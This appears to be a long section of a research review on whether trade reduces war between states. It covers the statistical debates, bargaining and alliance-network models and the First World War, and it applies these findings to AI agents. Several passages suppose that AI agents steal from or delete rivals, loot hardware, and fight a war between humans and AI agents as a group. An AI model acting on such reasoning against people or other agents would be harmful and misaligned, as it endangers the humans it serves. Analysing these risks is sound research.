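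Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, studied 1870 to 1938 and found that pairs of states with closer economic ties had more disputes. The data covered 14,341 pair-years, with 270 disputes and 14 wars. The dispute rate, about 1.9 percent of pair-years, is close to Thoenig's rate for nearby states and roughly 13 times the rate for all pairs. Barbieri's 2002 book, *The Liberal Illusion*, extended the study past the Second World War and again found that economic ties did not generally make pairs of states more peaceful.

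Much of the disagreement comes from how each side measured dependence. Barbieri used a partner's share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett divided trade with that partner by national income. Suppose a closed country's trade equals 5 percent of its income, and half of that trade is with one neighbour. The neighbour's share is 50 percent, but the country would lose trade worth only 2.5 percent of its income if the two stopped trading. If an open country's trade equals 80 percent of its income and a tenth of that trade is with the same neighbour, the neighbour's share is only 10 percent, but the trade at risk is worth 8 percent of income.

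In *Measure for Measure*, Gartzke and Li (2003) found that disputes were more common where trade shares were high and less common where trade was high relative to income. High shares tended to go with low openness to trade, so Barbieri's result may partly reflect a tendency for closed countries to get into more disputes. Trade relative to income is the better measure for the argument from opportunity cost, because it shows how much a country stands to lose. Some researchers use neither measure. *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025), for example, includes the dollar value of imports, which can make two large economies look closely tied even if their trade is a tiny part of what they produce.

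Hostile governments often don't publish what they buy from each other, so the trade data has gaps. Treating a gap as zero counts hostile pairs as having no trade, which makes trade seem to do more to prevent war. Dropping pairs with gaps may remove many of those most likely to fight. Oneal and Russett's side more often filled the gaps with estimates, while Barbieri's data left more of them empty. Filling a gap is reasonable where trade really was close to zero, but a gap can also mean that nobody kept good records.

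Schneider's review *Economics and Conflict* (2010, last updated 2023) reports two other replies to Barbieri. Oneal and Russett showed that Barbieri's measure of unequal dependence overlapped so much with ordinary measures of interdependence that it was difficult to separate their effects. Later researchers added each state's military power to the formula and again found that trade had a pacifying effect. These replies weaken the claim that trade causes disputes, but they also show that evidence for trade reducing disputes depends on including the right other variables.

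### Does trade bring peace, or peace bring trade?

Even if trading partners fight less, trade may not be the reason. Companies avoid countries that might soon be at war with their own, so peace could be causing the trade. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) found that trade between China and Japan grew as relations improved in the 1990s and weakened after 2010, when the two quarrelled over territory. Trade between Greece and Turkey and between Iran and Saudi Arabia also rose and fell with relations. These cases fit the idea that politics drives trade, but they don't rule out that trade also affects politics.

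In 2004 Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny estimated the effects of trade and conflict on each other simultaneously, and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Goenner (2011) repeated their calculation in *Simultaneity between Trade and Conflict*. The effect of conflict on trade had a p-value of 0.02, meaning that if there were no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least that large only 2 percent of the time. The estimated effect of trade was to increase conflict, but its p-value was 0.27. In 2005 Hyung Min Kim and David Rousseau had reported that trade strongly increased conflict, but the effect was no longer significant after Goenner corrected errors in their data.

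In *Trade Does Promote Peace*, Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) replied that Keshk and his co-authors had left distance out of their formula for conflict. Nearby countries trade more and also fight more, so leaving out distance makes trade look dangerous. Suppose trade halves the risk of a dispute everywhere, from 2 percent a year to 1 percent for nearby pairs and from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent for distant ones. If 80 percent of the pairs that trade heavily are near each other, but only 10 percent of the rest are, heavy traders will have disputes in 0.81 percent of years and the others in 0.29 percent, so trade will appear to almost triple the risk.

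When Hegre and colleagues controlled for distance, trade again reduced conflict. They also argued that leaders who know violence harms commerce would be irrational to ignore that loss. They are right, but a rational leader may still accept the loss if much more is at stake, as when the declining side in Fearon's argument attacks a rising rival.

In a follow-up the same year, the sceptics Keshk, Reuveny and Pollins (2010) varied how they treated distance, country size, trade data and the definition of conflict. By Goenner's count, trade significantly increased conflict in 8 of their versions, significantly reduced it in 8 and had no clear effect in 18. The three researchers thought a formula should not include both distance and a shared border.

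Goenner tried to settle the matter with better instruments. An instrument affects trade but has no other connection with conflict, so researchers can use it to isolate the part of trade that conflict did not cause. Goenner used the previous year's trade and the difference in land per person between the two countries, which gives them a reason to specialise and trade. With these instruments, trade and conflict each significantly reduced the other. When the model left out distance, the effect of trade was no longer significant and the instruments failed Goenner's tests. When it included distance but left out whether the countries shared a border, the instruments passed and the effect of trade had a p-value of 0.054.

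The previous year's trade is a questionable instrument, though. Old hostility between two states could have reduced their trade last year and also caused a dispute this year, and companies that expect a dispute may leave before it starts. Goenner's tests check whether the instruments give consistent estimates, so they could miss a flaw that both instruments share.

Researchers can also avoid confusing the effects of trade with those of lasting differences between pairs, such as geography, by comparing each pair only with itself. For example, they can check whether Greece and Turkey have fewer disputes in years when they trade more. Thoenig criticises most early studies for not doing this. But the comparison has to leave out pairs that have never had a dispute, because they provide no evidence about what changes their risk. At most 525 of the 18,336 pairs in Thoenig's data have had one.

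Studies with larger samples still disagree. Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019), used 243,225 observations from 1950 to 2000. They found that trade between two countries significantly promotes peace, especially if the countries share a border, and that this holds after allowing for trade and peace affecting each other. *The Trading Peace*, a course text that works through data for 1950 to 2014, got mixed results and found a significant effect only after trying several versions of the formula. Anyone who tries enough versions will eventually find a significant result by luck, and the risk is greater in this field because researchers can reasonably disagree about almost every term.

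On balance, the evidence suggests that trade between two states makes war between them somewhat less likely. Studies that find no effect or the opposite effect often have an identifiable flaw, such as failing to control for distance or using a trade measure that also reflects how closed the economies are. But the effect appears and disappears with small changes to the statistical formula, which probably wouldn't happen if it were strong.

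### How much trade does a war destroy?

Trade can deter war only if war interrupts trade. Some early studies found that war had little effect on trade, but Thoenig considers later ones more reliable. Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor, who studied 1870 to 1997, found that trade between enemies fell by 85 percent during a war and took about ten years to recover. Thoenig and two co-authors found a fall of only about 38 percent, but they studied the years after 1950, which had no world wars, and their data included displays of force as well as fighting.

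Smaller quarrels can also reduce trade. When France opposed the American plan to use force against Iraq in 2002 and 2003, trade between France and the United States fell by about 9 percent, although there were no sanctions and no risk of war between them. This makes it more plausible that trade discourages small disputes as well as wars.

Lost trade is usually much smaller than the other costs of war. Glick and Taylor estimate that the Second World War permanently cost the countries that fought it an average of 6.6 percent of national income, and that lost trade cost them another 2.5 percent. Losing trade therefore made the war about 38 percent more expensive. In the bargaining example with A and B, fighting cost each side 10 units and trade was worth 15 to each. With Glick and Taylor's proportions, trade would be worth about 4 units to each, and the bargaining range would widen from 20 units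 to about 28 instead of 50. That could still prevent a war between two sides that disagree slightly about their chances of winning, but not one in which striking first brings a large advantage.

The type of goods traded may matter too. Schneider cites Han Dorussen's finding that trade in manufactured goods deters conflict more than trade in food and raw materials, which an army can loot. Studies suggest that trade in metals and other natural resources may even raise the risk of war. Computing hardware is a manufactured good, but AI agents might be able to loot it too.

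### Capital markets and believable threats

Other researchers think market economies promote peace, and that trade is associated with peace because market economies trade a lot. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Erik Gartzke studied disputes since 1950 and added measures of economic development, shared foreign policy interests and how freely money could cross each country's borders to the statistical model. Trade relative to income then no longer had a clear effect. Gartzke reasoned that developed countries gain little from conquering land, because their wealth comes mostly from skills and capital that are hard to seize. Development also gives a country the means to fight far from home, so he expected it to bring peace mainly between neighbours.

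Open capital markets could help in a different way, by making threats believable. Suppose a government values a disputed island at either 30 or 8 units, and its rival doesn't know which. If the government loses nothing by threatening war, it will do so either way, and the rival learns nothing. Now suppose that investors pull out whenever the government makes a threat, and that it loses 10 units as a result. A government that values the island at 8 would be worse off even if the threat won it the island, while one that values it at 30 would gain 20. The rival can therefore believe the threat and settle without a war.

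Gartzke, Li and Boehmer found support for this in data on disputes. The account directly addresses Fearon's problem of private information, but it requires investors to punish threats. Schneider objects that these models don't explain what investors would do. In the 1990s, American share prices rose when the confrontation with Iraq intensified, apparently because investors had feared something worse. If markets sometimes reward threats, a rival can't infer much from a government's willingness to make one.

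Agents that trade could send the same kind of signal by giving up a deposit or cancelling a valuable contract. The loss has to be large enough to deter a bluffing agent, which may be hard to arrange when one agent is far richer than the other. Proof that an agent is willing to fight also would not solve a commitment problem.

### Peace between contract-based economies

Michael Mousseau attributed peace to the way people make a living. In some societies, most people rely on relatives or a patron for work and loans. In others, they mainly make contracts with strangers, so they need a state that enforces contracts for everyone. He argued that people in contract-based economies also benefit when foreigners can make and keep contracts, because foreigners are potential customers and suppliers. Two governments that answer to such people would share an interest in an orderly world market and have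 little reason to fight each other.

Mousseau used life insurance to measure how far an economy relies on contracts. A life insurance company pays out only after the buyer dies, so people who buy a policy must trust strangers to keep a promise and courts to enforce it. In *The Democratic Peace Unraveled* (2013), Mousseau reported that countries with a lot of life insurance kept the peace with each other, and that democracy no longer explained peace once the analysis accounted for life insurance.

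Life insurance is a doubtful measure of how much an economy relies on contracts. Rich people buy more of it, generous state pensions reduce the need for it, and some religious authorities disapprove of it. Records are missing for many countries and years, so Mousseau had to fill gaps with estimates. Peace could also increase sales of life insurance, since insurers prefer countries that aren't likely to be at war. Allan Dafoe, Oneal and Russett disputed Mousseau's conclusion about democracy in the same year.

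Schneider likewise concludes that theories of a capitalist peace do not displace the finding that democracies rarely fight one another. Schneider cites an analysis by Kosuke Imai and James Lo, who found the evidence for this democratic peace statistically more robust than the link between smoking and lung cancer. Schneider calls the evidence on trade and war between pairs of states mixed. AI agents could trade heavily, but they have no obvious equivalent of democratic governments.

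### Recent reviews and estimates

Martin, Gartzke and Zhang (2015), in *Trade and War*, also called the evidence inconclusive and wanted researchers to connect it more closely to bargaining theory. They distinguished between trade that constrains states by giving them more to lose from war, trade that informs them about each other's resolve, and trade that changes what they want. Mansfield (2021), in *International Trade and Conflict*, identified three waves of research since 1980 and thought the latest had made significant headway on how these effects work. Commitment problems are still a large gap, and the encyclopedia article *Economic Interdependence and Conflict* recommends that future research concentrate on them. The usual statistical formula includes the current balance of power but not how each side expects it to change, which could be the most important factor among fast-improving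 AI agents.

Thoenig combined a bargaining model with trade data to estimate what war would cost particular countries. The model assumes that war makes a country 8 percent less productive and greatly reduces its trade, and that governments care only about the economic consequences. As Ukraine traded less with Russia, the estimated cost to Ukraine of a major war between them fell from 18 percent of consumption in the mid-1990s to less than 9 percent in 2018. The estimated chance that the two countries would settle a dispute peacefully was 100 percent until 2014 and had fallen to 94 percent by 2018. For China and the United States, whose trade grew enormously, the estimated chance rose to 100 percent in 2001 and stayed there.

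These numbers are less informative than they look, because Thoenig set the amount of uncertainty in the model to match the spread of its estimated war costs, not how often countries had fought. A dispute over Taiwan could also involve motives unrelated to consumption. The estimates are more useful for showing which country has to make concessions to keep the peace. In 1999 Ukraine would have had to concede the equivalent of 4.6 percent of its consumption to avoid a major war with Russia, because it had much more to lose than Russia did. By 2018 this had fallen to 1 percent.

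Thoenig found no simple worldwide relationship between trade and conflict over the past two centuries. Trade was growing in the decades before the First World War, and both trade and conflict declined between the wars. But since 1960, countries have on average spent a smaller share of their income on their militaries as world trade has grown. This is only a correlation, and the end of the Cold War could explain much of it, but it is some evidence against the fear that trade generally leads to more arming.

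### From states to AI agents

Wars can be frequent among many agents even if any given pair rarely fights. A thousand AI agents would form 499,500 pairs. They would fight about 100 wars a year if each pair fought as often as an average pair of states, and about 800 if each fought as often as two nearby states. Trade that halved the risk would still leave many wars at these rates, although AI agents might be far more peaceful than states, or less peaceful. Most of the statistics also treat each pair as separate from the rest, but a state that loses one trading partner can often find another.

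Distance is one of the best predictors of war between states, and controlling for it restores the effect of trade in several studies. AI agents that communicate over a network have no borders. Their nearest equivalent might be access to each other's systems or competition for the same power supply, but there are not two centuries of data on either, as there are on states. Attacks between agents may also be harder to count, because an agent could steal from another without anyone learning who did it, while a government can hardly hide a war that kills 1,000 soldiers.

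States usually survive their wars, and most can expect to be trading with each other again ten years later. An AI agent that deleted its rival could never resume trade with it, so the agent would lose more by attacking a good customer than a state would, unless the attacker's owner was about to replace it.

In another way, trade might restrain AI agents more than states. When a state goes to war, its government decides, but its companies lose their customers. Schneider points out that theories of commercial peace rarely explain how those losses affect the government's choice. An AI agent that traded on its own account would both decide and bear the loss. Today's agents are more like governments, though, because they trade for their owners, who would bear the loss.

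States have no common court, so they are a useful guide to AI agents outside the law but a poor one to agents under it. If a court could make an attacker return what it took, agents might keep the peace even where states with the same amount of trade would not. The studies of pairs of states cannot test this, because no state in them could rely on such a court. Mousseau's theory comes closest, but it concerns contracts enforced within each country, not between the two countries that might fight.

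The evidence is even weaker for peace between AI agents and humans. *Size Asymmetry, Trade, and Militarized Conflict* (Hegre, 2004) concluded that trade reduces the incentive to fight most clearly when two states are of similar size. Two AI agents with similar resources might resemble such a pair, but a highly capable agent and a person whose land and electricity it could use would not.

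## What changes when everyone has many trading partners

Statistics on pairs of states largely ignore the other partners each state can still trade with after it breaks with one. Suppose an agent's trade is worth 100 a year, split equally among its partners. If it has two partners and attacks one, it loses 50 a year until it finds a substitute. If it has fifty partners, it loses only 2 a year. It loses more if the remaining partners also cut back their trade with it.

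| Number of partners | Others trade as before | Others cut back by 12% | Others cut back by half | Others stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 56 | 75 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 21 | 55 | 100 |
| 50 | 2 | 14 | 51 | 100 |

The 12 percent is the fall in trade between warring and neutral countries that Thoenig reports from Glick and Taylor's data, which include both world wars. Some of that fall may reflect blockades and dangerous seas rather than any intent to punish. At that rate, an attacker with fifty partners still loses about six times as much trade with bystanders as with its victim. As an agent gains partners, whether trade restrains it depends more on how the bystanders respond.

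### Trade with the enemy and trade with everyone else

*Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) models two countries in a dispute, each of which knows better than the other how it would fare in a war. They can negotiate in whatever way suits them best, but either can walk out. Talks fail less often when the countries would lose more by going to war.

War makes both countries less productive and makes trade between them more expensive, but goods from other countries remain available at close to the old price. A country that buys a lot from its enemy therefore loses more by fighting. One that buys a lot from elsewhere loses less, because less of what it consumes comes from the two damaged economies. The chance that a dispute turns into a conflict is

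1 − [σλ/(σ − 1) + xb − (λ/(σ − 1) − y)m]² / V²

where b is imports from the enemy and m is imports from everyone else, both as shares of income. War destroys a share λ of productive capacity, and raises the cost of trading with the enemy by x and with everyone else by y. V measures how uncertain the two sides are about each other, and σ measures how easily buyers can replace one country's goods with another's.

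Suppose σ is 8, which is close to the usual estimates, war destroys 14 percent of capacity, x is 40 percent, y is zero and V is 20 percent. If the countries don't trade at all, 36 percent of disputes turn into conflicts. If each imports 5 percent of its income from the other, the figure falls to 19 percent. If each also imports 50 percent of its income from the rest of the world, it rises to 28 percent.

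Outside trade has the opposite effect if third countries cut it sharply enough in response to a war, because a country that depends on them then has more to lose. In Thoenig's later version of the model, with war lowering productivity by 8 percent, the turning point comes when neutral countries' trade with the two sides falls by about 32 percent. In the historical data, it falls by only 12 percent. Below the turning point, outside trade has a weak effect relative to its size. With Thoenig's parameters, it takes about 8.5 percentage points of imports from elsewhere to cancel the effect of one point of imports from the enemy.

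But most countries import far more from the rest of the world than from any one rival, so the weak force can still outweigh the strong one. Martin and colleagues showed that, with enough countries, making trade cheaper everywhere at once makes war more likely between every pair. With the numbers in the example and countries of equal size, this requires more than 22 countries. If the world consists of two coalitions, neither can buy from anyone else, so cheaper trade always makes war between them less likely. The model therefore predicts more local wars and fewer world wars as trade spreads.

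### How large the two effects are

Martin and colleagues tested the model on data from 1950 to 2000. Their main sample has 223,788 observations, each covering one pair of states in one year, and includes 1,223 conflicts. Only 134 were wars, and the rest were lesser uses or displays of force. They first checked that conflicts affect trade as the model assumes. Trade between the two sides fell sharply and took about 17 years to recover. Each side's exports to other countries did not clearly change, and its imports from them fell by at most about 5 percent.

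To separate cause from effect, they related conflicts to trade from four years earlier and controlled for distance, past conflicts, alliances, democracy and how similarly the two states voted at the United Nations. They also compared each pair of states with itself over time.

Finally, they used two instruments. One was the lower tariffs that the European Economic Community offered poor countries from 1971, which gave those countries a reason to trade more with Europe but no obvious reason to trade more with one another. The other was a pair's distance from the world's large economies, which changes as other countries grow. This measure excluded any country that had ever fought either member of the pair.

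Pairs of states less than 1,000 km apart had a 4.46 percent chance of a conflict in 2000. Martin and colleagues estimated what that chance would have been if trade had returned to its 1970 level and nothing else had changed.

| Trade that returns to its 1970 level | Chance of a conflict in 2000 |
|---|---|
| None | 4.46% |
| Trade between the two states | 4.81% |
| Their trade with everyone else | 3.41% |
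| Both | 3.67% |

By this estimate, thirty years of globalisation raised the risk of conflict between neighbouring states by about a fifth, roughly as much as if they had been at peace for twenty fewer years. The effect was much smaller for states 1,000 to 2,000 km apart and close to zero beyond that. This fits with the average distance between states in conflict halving over the period.

The evidence that outside trade raises the risk of conflict is stronger than the evidence that trade between two states lowers it. When Martin and colleagues compared each pair of states with itself over time without using the instruments, they found a clear effect for outside trade but not for trade within the pair. They attributed this to poor records of trade between hostile states. Both effects were clear when they used the instruments. But the instruments have weaknesses. In the yearly data, remote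 pairs traded more with each other but, unexpectedly, also traded more with outsiders. Growth in nearby economies could also affect peace directly, for example by giving both states a powerful neighbour to fear.

They could not test the prediction about world wars, because there were none after 1950. In *Civil Wars and International Trade* (2008), the same three economists found something similar within countries. They concluded that openness to foreign trade may deter the most severe civil wars, which destroy the most trade, but may make smaller ones more likely, because foreign goods can replace what people used to buy from their compatriots.

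Thoenig reviews several later tests. Vincent Vicard found that two states' trade with other countries made disputes between them more likely to escalate, but he found no clear effect of their trade with each other. Massimo Morelli and Tommaso Sonno found fewer conflicts between states that traded more with each other relative to their trade with everyone else. Costas Hadjiyiannis and co-authors found that trade agreements reduced conflict among members but increased it between members and outsiders. Vicard also found that customs unions and common markets cut the chance of a dispute becoming a war by about two-thirds, even after he allowed for how much the members traded. Looser agreements had no such effect. Regular meetings and shared institutions may therefore keep the peace better than trade.

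In Thoenig's simulations, opening up to more trade can raise a country's consumption but make peace less likely. If Ukraine had joined the European Union's single market in 2018, its consumption would have been about 4.4 percent higher. But Ukraine and Russia would have bought less from each other, Ukraine would have bought more from other countries, and the chance of the two settling a dispute peacefully would have dropped by about 11 percentage points. If two typical neighbours stopped all foreign trade, their chance of settling a dispute peacefully would rise by 43 points, but each would lose about 16 percent of its consumption. France and Germany would become less safe if they did the same, because they buy so much from each other. These figures come from the same rough model as his other estimates, and they suggest that countries that gave up trade for the sake of peace would lose a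 lot of consumption.

### Alliances that hold only with trade

Third countries stay neutral in Martin and colleagues' model, but they can join the fighting in Jackson and Nei's *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014). A country can attack together with its allies, and the victim is defended by those of its own allies who aren't part of the attack. The stronger side wins, after adjusting for any advantage that attackers or defenders have.

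Jackson and Nei first left out trade and asked which networks of alliances could last. A lasting network had to meet three conditions: no country is open to a successful attack, no two countries could form an alliance that lets them conquer a third, and every alliance is necessary, since maintaining one takes resources. They proved that no network with any alliances in it meets all three, however strong or weak the countries are.

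The proof relies on allies changing sides. In a simple example, four countries are equally strong, and attackers win if they outnumber the defenders. Anna's country is allied with Ben's, and Carl's with Dora's. Anna needs Ben's help, because Carl and Dora would outnumber her without it. But Carl can offer Ben an alliance, and then three countries attack Anna's. Whenever a country needs an ally for its defence, the attackers gain by recruiting that ally. Without trade, the only stable outcome is to have no alliances, and even that is stable only if the weakest country can hold off the two strongest.

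Trade gives each country more potential defenders, because countries keep partners for commercial reasons even when they don't need them for defence. It also makes a country hesitate to help conquer one of its own customers. Suppose each country has ten partners and any two countries share at most three. The network is then stable, however large the spoils, if attackers need at least 1.83 times the defenders' strength to win. If the spoils are worth no more than twice what a country gains from its last trading partner, any network in which each country has ten partners is stable as long as attackers need at least 1.22 times the defenders' strength. With d partners each, this minimum ratio is (d + 1)/(d − 1), which falls to 1.04 for fifty partners.

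The condition on spoils is harder to meet than it looks. Countries in the model add partners until another one is no longer worth the cost, so the last partner may be worth very little. The condition would then hold only if the spoils were also small. Otherwise, peace depends on defenders coming to the attacked country's aid.

Real allies do not always take sides. South Korea and Japan, both allies of the United States, claim the same islands. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* points out that South Korea's allies increased their trade with Japan during the dispute, and that the United States declined to say who owns the islands. They might have responded differently to an invasion, but the case shows that a bystander that trades profitably with both sides may prefer to stay out.

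### The decline of war after 1950

Jackson and Nei compared their model with two centuries of history. The average country had 2.5 alliances from 1816 to 1950 and 10.5 from 1951 to 2003. Between those periods, the share of alliances that disappeared within five years fell from about three in ten to one in twenty. Wars per pair of states also fell by about nine-tenths, from 0.00059 a year in 1820–1949 to 0.00006 in 1950–2000.

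Part of that drop comes from the growing number of states. There were 75 in 1950 and 192 in 2003, so the number of pairs grew from 2,775 to 18,336. If the number of wars had stayed the same, that growth alone would have cut wars per pair by 85 percent. Most new pairs, such as Bolivia and Botswana, were never likely to fight, so wars per country is a better measure. Jackson and Nei compared the years before and after 1960 and found that it still fell by about two-thirds.

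The average country had about three trading partners in 1870, and later had between 17 and 34, depending on what counts as a partner. Exports changed much less as a share of the world economy. Pacific Standard's *War and Peace … and International Trade* notes that they made up about 12 percent in 1913, just before the First World War, fell to 7 percent by 1950 and returned to 12 percent only in 1973. The total amount of trade therefore doesn't explain the decline in war.

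In Jackson and Nei's data for 1950 to 2000, each additional trading partner was associated with about 8 percent lower odds that a country was at war with a neighbour, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. Countries that traded more with their allies were also less often at war. This link was clearer, but became less so when Jackson and Nei compared each country only with itself. These results may not conflict with those of Martin and colleagues, who found that trade with other countries makes two countries more likely to fight each other. Jackson and Nei looked at how many partners a country has and whether it fights anyone, while Martin and colleagues looked at how much two countries buy from others and whether those two fight each other. Extra partners may give a country both substitutes for its enemy's goods and friends who discourage attacks.

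Nuclear weapons are the most obvious rival explanation for the decline in wars. Jackson and Nei reply that their model allows for any difference in military power, including nuclear weapons, and that alliances remain unstable without trade. If every country had nuclear weapons, there could be peace but no alliances. This explains why nuclear weapons alone didn't produce today's alliances, but it doesn't show that trade prevented the wars. They assume, in the model without trade, that conquering a country is worthwhile, but nuclear retaliation may deter an attack because even the winner would lose its cities.

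They consider three other explanations. The division of the world into an American and a Soviet bloc can't explain why peace continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. International organisations might have persuaded everyone to punish aggressors, but the world did not unite against many smaller attacks. The spread of democracy might have helped, but studies they cite found that poor democracies fight each other quite often, so wealth and trade may explain much of the peace among democracies. Other researchers consider the link between democracy and peace more robust. Rising incomes and new technology could also have contributed, and two centuries of one world's history are too little evidence to separate all these causes.

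### Ties through third parties

Two states can depend on each other without trading directly. Suppose one sells steel to a country that turns it into machines for the other. A war between the two states would interrupt both sales, but the usual statistics would not reflect this potential loss because the two states' direct trade is zero.

Dorussen and Ward (2010), in *Trade networks and the Kantian peace*, argued that measures of dependence and openness miss the classical liberals' idea that trade connects people and makes them feel part of a global community. They therefore added measures of the whole trade network to Russett and Oneal's statistical model. In *Liberal Peace en Economische Diplomatie* (2010), they distinguished the diffuse effects of that network from the concentrated effects of direct ties between two states. Lupu and Traag (2013), in *Trading Communities, the Networked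 Structure of International Relations, and the Kantian Peace*, studied trading communities, groups of states with dense trade among themselves. Two members may trade little with each other but share many customers, and customers hurt by a war between the two would have reason to stop it.

*Triangulating War* (2018) lists both pairs of researchers among those who use trade networks to explain why democracies rarely fight each other. It also reports that Zeev Maoz and co-authors found less conflict between states with similar positions in the trade network, such as two states that trade with much the same partners. But rich industrial economies tend to have similar positions, and they may avoid fighting each other for other reasons.

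*Kantian Fractionalization Predicts the Conflict Propensity of the International System* (2014) combines trade, democracy and international organisations into one measure of how divided the world is, and finds that the measure predicts how much conflict there will be worldwide. This is some support for the idea that a connected world is safer even if trade with outsiders makes a particular pair of countries less safe. But a combined measure can't show how much of the effect comes from trade.

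### If agents can switch suppliers in seconds

The evidence for these findings comes from states, so applying them to AI agents is inference. The finding about outside trade seems most relevant, since software agents might replace a supplier far faster than a country can. If an agent with fifty partners loses one and replaces it within a minute, it loses about four millionths of a unit of trade instead of 2 units. The prospect of losing trade with any particular victim would then barely deter the agent from harming it.

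This depends on whether the suppliers are interchangeable. Martin and colleagues warned that their result might reverse if goods from different countries are complements, meaning that one is little use without the other. An agent that designs chips may have thousands of possible customers but depend on one factory to make the chips. Its trade with everyone else would then give it more reason to keep the peace with the factory.

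Fast switching also means that bystanders lose very little when they punish an attacker by refusing to trade with it, because they can quickly find another customer. This removes one of the main reasons why states keep trading with aggressors. But the attacker can switch too. Suppose it trades two units with each of 50 partners, and 40 of them, including its victim, cut it off. It loses 80 of its 100 units of trade if the other ten can't sell it more than before, but nothing if each can sell it five times as much.

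Almost every software supplier might therefore have to join a boycott for it to work, since any supplier that stays out can copy itself to meet the extra demand. A boycott by the owners of data centres or power stations could work with fewer members, because new data centres and power stations take a long time to build.

Such agents would probably struggle to meet Jackson and Nei's condition on spoils. If finding a partner takes almost no effort, agents will keep adding partners until the last one is worth almost nothing to them, and they would gain more by stealing even a little from that partner than by continuing to trade with it. Peace would then depend on other agents defending the victim, and an attack through software might be over before they could respond.

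If the models apply to AI agents, we should expect frequent small attacks among them but few wars that divide the whole economy, because a general war would leave no outside suppliers to replace lost trading partners. Humans could not rely on this for protection. A war between humans and AI agents as a group would also leave no outside suppliers, but agents that already bought nearly everything from one another would not need any.

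## Cases in which economic ties failed to prevent war or raised the stakes

Researchers can use statistics to estimate how much trade lowers the risk of war, but they need the records of a particular war to learn what a government feared when it decided to fight, and even those don't always show it. The records might show, for example, that ministers attacked because they expected to run out of oil, but not how often that happens. Looking only at wars also gives a misleading picture of what trade does. Suppose trade halves the yearly risk of war from 2 percent to 1 percent. Among a hundred pairs of trading states, about one pair will still fight each year, and historians will write far more about that pair than about the one that trade kept from fighting.

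### The First World War

Europe's trade and cross-border investment grew quickly for four decades before 1914, and its main trading powers then fought a war that killed more than 10 million people. The World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* points out that the writer Norman Angell did not argue beforehand that such a war was impossible, although critics of the commercial peace often say he did.

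Angell (1909), in *The Great Illusion*, argued that conquest does not pay. Modern wealth depends on credit and contracts, so a conqueror who confiscates property destroys much of its value and damages his own country's banks and trade. If he respects property, the conquered people keep their wealth. Angell wrote that no individual German gained a single mark's worth of Alsatian property when Germany annexed Alsace. Investors also did not seem to think that armies made a country's wealth safer. Belgian bonds that paid 3 a year sold for 96, while German bonds that paid the same sold for 82, so lenders accepted 3.1 percent from Belgium but wanted 3.7 percent from Germany.

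After war broke out in the Balkans in 1912, Angell (1912) answered his critics in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War*: "it is not the likelihood of war which is the illusion, but its benefits." He thought war would become less likely as people came to understand this. The First World War is therefore weak evidence against his economic argument, though it does count against relying on leaders to understand it in time.

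The First World War is stronger evidence against the claim that heavy trade prevents war. However, *Trading on Preconceptions* (Gartzke and Lupu, 2012) argues that the war did not begin among the states that traded most with one another. It divides Europe into two economic groups, the more closely linked of which consisted mainly of Britain, France, Germany and Russia. In 1913, these four states and Italy each did an average of 10.3 percent of their trade with each of the others. The average among the eastern powers, including Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire and the Balkan states, was 5 percent.

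Britain and France came close to war over Siam in 1893 and East Africa in 1898, as did France and Germany over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, but all four crises ended peacefully. In the less connected east, disputes led to wars in 1876, 1878, 1885, 1897, 1912 and 1913, and the First World War began there too, between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Serbia had once depended on exports to Austria-Hungary, but it found other buyers after Austria-Hungary refused to buy its livestock in 1906. By 1914 the two countries had little trade left to lose.

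This explains where the war started better than why it spread. Gartzke and Lupu's own figures for 1913 show heavy trade between states that were enemies a year later.

| Pair | Share of the first state's trade | Share of the second state's trade | In August 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia | 13.5% | 45.5% | Enemies |
| Germany and Britain | 11.8% | 10.0% | Enemies |
| France and Germany | 11.7% | 7.0% | Enemies |
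| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 9.3% | 37.0% | Allies |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia | 4.2% | 3.5% | Enemies |

Gartzke and Lupu blame alliances for the spread of World War I. Germany and Russia had so much trade to lose that neither could easily convince the other it would fight. Each made its threats more believable by committing firmly to an ally with less to lose, which gave Austria-Hungary and Serbia a large say in whether the great powers went to war. Germany and Russia also each expected the other to back down, as had happened in earlier crises. An AI agent that promises to join any fight its partner starts would run the same risk of being drawn into a war, however much it trades with the partner's enemies.

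Gartzke and Lupu concede that they cannot show that trade made leaders hold back before 1914. Their best evidence comes from the Moroccan crisis of 1911. French lenders withdrew short-term loans from Berlin, German share prices fell sharply, financiers called for calm, and Germany backed down. But the crisis also encouraged preparations for war, according to the historian William Mulligan, whose book is the subject of Engelsberg Ideas' *Did globalisation cause the First World War?* It had shown Germany how vulnerable its financial ties made it, and Germany responded partly by enlarging its army, while British planners studied how to ruin the German economy in a future war.

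### When a state expects to lose its trade

Dependence can thus make a state cautious or make it want to escape. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay, finds considerable evidence for both effects. The political scientist Dale Copeland tried to reconcile them in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), arguing that dependence encourages peace when a state expects trade to continue and war when it expects its partners to cut trade off.

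Copeland illustrated this with a state that produces 100 units a year on its own and 110 with trade. Because trade leads the state to specialise, its output falls to 85 if its partner stops selling. Copeland therefore measured its dependence as 25 units, which is the 10 it gains from trade plus the 15 it would lose in adjusting to a cut-off.

Now suppose a war would leave this state with 95 units on average. If it had never traded, it would keep the peace, because peace would leave it with 100. If it trades and thinks the trade is 90 percent likely to continue, peace is worth 107.5, so it has even less reason to attack. But if it puts the chance at only 20 percent, peace is worth 90, and it attacks. In this example, trade leads the state to attack whenever it puts the chance below 40 percent.

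In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, by McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), Patrick Shea objected that a state that loses its trade can eventually return to producing 100 units by making for itself what it used to buy. Copeland replied that its rivals may have grown to 115, 120 or 130 in the meantime. The objection would be even weaker in a fast-growing AI economy. If everyone else's output doubled each month, an agent that stopped growing for three months while it looked for new chips would shrink to an eighth of its former relative size.

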